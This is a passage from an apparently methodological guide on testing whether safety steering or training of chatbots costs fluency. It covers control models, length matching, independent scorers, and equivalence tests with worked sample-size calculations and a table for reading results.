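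A control model can show whether the safety part of the training caused a change in fluency. Researchers train it on the same conversations, for the same number of steps and with the same kind of loss, but leave out the signal that favours safe replies. In Das and Srihari's study, such a control would rank candidate replies by BLEU alone and also skip the prosocial reranking during decoding. If the control's fluency scores rise as much as the safety-trained model's, the additional training explains the gain. When the safety method is to put examples in the prompt, the control uses an equal number of ordinary dialogues, and for activation steering it uses a vector of the same length in a random direction.

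When the safety signal is in the choice of training data, a researcher cannot remove it without changing the data. The closest control is a model trained on ordinary replies to the same prompts, similar in length and style and preferably by the same writers.

### Matching the length

Longer replies can hide a loss of fluency by making a chatbot more appealing. Roller and colleagues tested a chatbot with a 20-token minimum reply length, which won 83% of comparisons, and tried three other fixed lengths on the same chatbot.

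| Minimum length (tokens) | Wins with the minimum (%) | Wins without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 48 |
| 10 | 68 | 32 |
| 20 | 83 | 17 |
| 40 | 82 | 18 |

If steering also makes replies longer, the effect of length on the score could easily outweigh the effect of slightly worse writing. Overlap scores also depend on length. In the 2016 study of dialogue metrics, average BLEU-2 was 0.074 when the reply and reference were similar in length and 0.042 when they differed by more than about six words. People's ratings hardly differed between the two groups (2.66 and 2.57).

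Researchers can set the same length limits for both models or compare only pairs of responses of similar length. They should also report the unmatched result, because steering can make responses too long, and matching would hide that.

### Keeping the scorer separate from the training

The classifier that measures safety should not have been used in training or decoding, and should preferably have learned from different data, unlike the two related classifiers in Das and Srihari's study.

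The same applies to the model that calculates output perplexity. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 models of different sizes and scored their texts with the original models. GPT-2 Small assigned lower perplexity to text from its own fine-tuned version (21.1) than to text from the fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (24.4). OPT-2.7B, an unrelated model, reversed the ranking (24.2 and 17.2). If researchers steer a model and score its text with the original version, perplexity partly measures how far the steered model has moved from the original, even if its text is just as fluent.

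### Why "not significant" does not mean "no cost"

Suppose judges choose the better-written reply in 200 independent comparisons, and they choose the steered model's reply in 47% of them. The usual test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the models were equally good. It would occur often, so the result is not significant. But that doesn't show that the models are equal, because other explanations also fit the result.

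The 95% margin of error for a roughly even split of n comparisons is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 200 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the steered model's true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 54%. That range includes a win rate of 41%, which is 9 points below parity (own calculation). A study of this size would also probably miss a moderate cost. If the true split were 45 to 55, it would find a significant difference only about 29% of the time (own calculation).

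One test by Roller and colleagues was probably too small to detect a real difference between two chatbots. The one with 2.7 billion parameters beat the one with 90 million by 57% to 43% in about 140 comparisons, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in separate tests against Meena, a Google chatbot, the larger model won 75% of comparisons and the smaller one 61%, so the larger model was probably better.

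In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses, before collecting data, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, for instance 5 points either side of an even split. The researcher then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero as in a standard test, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption.

To do this, the researcher runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the steered model's true win rate is 45% or lower, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the true rate lies between those limits. An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that it lies entirely within the same limits.

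The 90% interval for the 47–53 result runs from about 41% to 53%, so the result fails the test. Even a 50–50 split would fail with 200 comparisons, because its interval would run from 44% to 56%. No result can pass with fewer than about 270 comparisons (own calculation).

The number needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the models are truly equal, is:

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 860

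Here 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 1.282 gives each of the two tests a 90% chance of success, so both succeed about 80% of the time. If the steered model is slightly worse, with a true split of 49 to 51, the number needed rises to about 1,000. A researcher who only wants to rule out a loss can drop the upper limit and needs about 620 (own calculation).

These numbers hold only if the comparisons are independent. Three people who judge the same pair of replies tend to agree, so their votes contain less information than votes on three different pairs. If the correlation between their votes is 0.5, each vote is worth half an independent one. The researcher would then need about 1,720 votes on 570 pairs (own calculation).

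The researcher also needs to justify the margin. With a 10-point margin and enough data, a true 57–43 split would count as equivalence, even if the winning model had 30 times as many parameters as the losing one. A researcher could instead base the margin on the damage test, by measuring how judges vote when a known share of replies contains errors that users would mind.

Equivalence tests also work for automatic scores, with confidence intervals from repeated training runs. But they can't fix a bad metric. F1 ignores word order, so with enough data, a model and a copy that shuffles the words in its responses would pass an equivalence test on F1 at any margin.

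### Reading the results

The table applies when the researcher has compared the steered model with an unsteered one. "Margin" means the limits set in advance for the equivalence test.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The score is flat, but it also stays flat on damaged replies | Nothing about fluency |
| The fake model with one canned reply scores as well as the steered model | The score can't show that replies are relevant or varied |
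| Reference scores improve for prosocial references and worsen for others | The content has changed; fluency is undecided |
| A control without the safety signal improves just as much | The additional training caused the gain, not safety |
| Output perplexity falls and repetition rises | A possible loss that perplexity hides |
| Output perplexity rises, but human fluency ratings stay within the margin | Less predictable wording, with no loss larger than the margin |
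| The overall average is flat, but the affected prompts score worse | A cost in the conversations where steering acts |
| The steered model wins only when its replies are longer | An effect of length, which may hide worse writing |
| The human comparison is not significant, and its interval extends beyond the margin | Undecided; more comparisons are needed |
| The difference is significant, but its interval lies within the margin | A real difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard |
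| The whole interval lies below the lower limit | A cost larger than the margin |
| On affected prompts, judges who notice planted errors give a result whose interval lies within the margin | No fluency cost larger than the margin, for that model and those prompts |
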